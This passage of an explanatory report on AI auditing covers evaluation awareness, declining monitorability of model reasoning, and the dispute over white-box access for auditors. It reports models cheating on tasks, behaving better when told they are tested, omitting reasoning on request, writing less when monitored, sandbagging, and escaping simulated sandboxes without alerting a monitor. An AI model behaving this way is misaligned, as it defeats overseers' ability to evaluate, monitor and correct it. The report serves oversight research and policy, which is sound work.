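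Newer models may react more strongly to being told that a task is from a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and the post calls the results very tentative.

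*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test did not significantly change the results, but telling it what the test measured did. A wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

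The two findings are compatible, because the line added for Fable 5.2 revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, an auditor needs to know what the model thinks the test is for. A probe that gives a single score for test awareness cannot provide this. An NLA description might, but nobody has shown that it would do so reliably.

Written reasoning used to be the easiest place to look for such beliefs, but it is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes how several of the properties that let people oversee a model are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

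The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had only solved problems that would take about six. An auditor can learn less from a model's written reasoning when the model can work out more without writing. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified parts of their reasoning when told to, although this was hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.

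In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off.

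In 96% of the runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew about a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

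These changes make internal evidence more attractive but do not improve the tools. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, calls white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to replace what auditors may lose. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced methods remain experimental. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that people can interpret models' activations partly because of how developers now build the models, and that this could change too.

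### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, before test awareness became such a large concern. As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading closed models then relied mainly on inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and will tend to miss rare failures such as planted triggers.

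An auditor with only chat access cannot tell the model apart from the filters around it. If an assistant gives a harmless answer, the model may be sound, or a filter may have blocked a harmful one. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study what causes them, and train the model to test whether it has a dormant ability.

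The experiments since then support this only in part. Training revealed Cedar in the sandbagging game after prompting failed. In AuditBench, however, the most successful set-ups were black-box. Casper and colleagues show that deeper access permits more kinds of test. Access does not determine how much an auditor finds with those tests. Their other main conclusion, that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, holds regardless.

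Developers have objected to deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The security objection is more serious, because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run programs on the model indirectly and get the results but can't copy the weights. They say this allows all the attacks, interpretability methods and training that full access does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a summary of the paper by Apollo Research, a contributing organisation, accepts that theft is a real danger. It suggests that evaluators could also work in a secure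 room, and points out that the cybersecurity industry has solved similar problems.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an auditor can see confidential evidence safely and still be unable to publish it. This happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR listed what it had to leave out, but readers still have to trust its reading of evidence that METR itself said often had several plausible interpretations.

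EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The sandbagging game supports her point, because the blue team had the full weights and still accused three harmless models. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to have expertise, including knowing how tests can go wrong, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

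### What companies and regulators have promised

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. In September, the six had signed an accord with the White House that set no dates. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditors are to check the safety of the companies' models, and each company will also set up its own team to do so.

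By 31 January 2027, the companies are also to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review whether they are keeping to the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The commitment, as Reuters reports it, does not mention access to a model's internals or training for auditors. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who can only chat with the model.

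The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Apollo Research, the code includes activations and written reasoning, where appropriate, in "adequate access" for a developer's in-house evaluators. It also calls for evaluations of high scientific and technical rigour, and for methods that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators.

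Apollo Research wants official guidelines to specify what access evaluators should get under the code. It recommends a minimum that includes activations, raw reasoning and permission to train the model. It also recommends that if a developer uses steering to reduce test awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators should get an equivalent, and that the same should apply to any other access the developer's staff relied on, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Apollo Research carries out such evaluations itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its recommendations don't cover training evaluators to use the tools.
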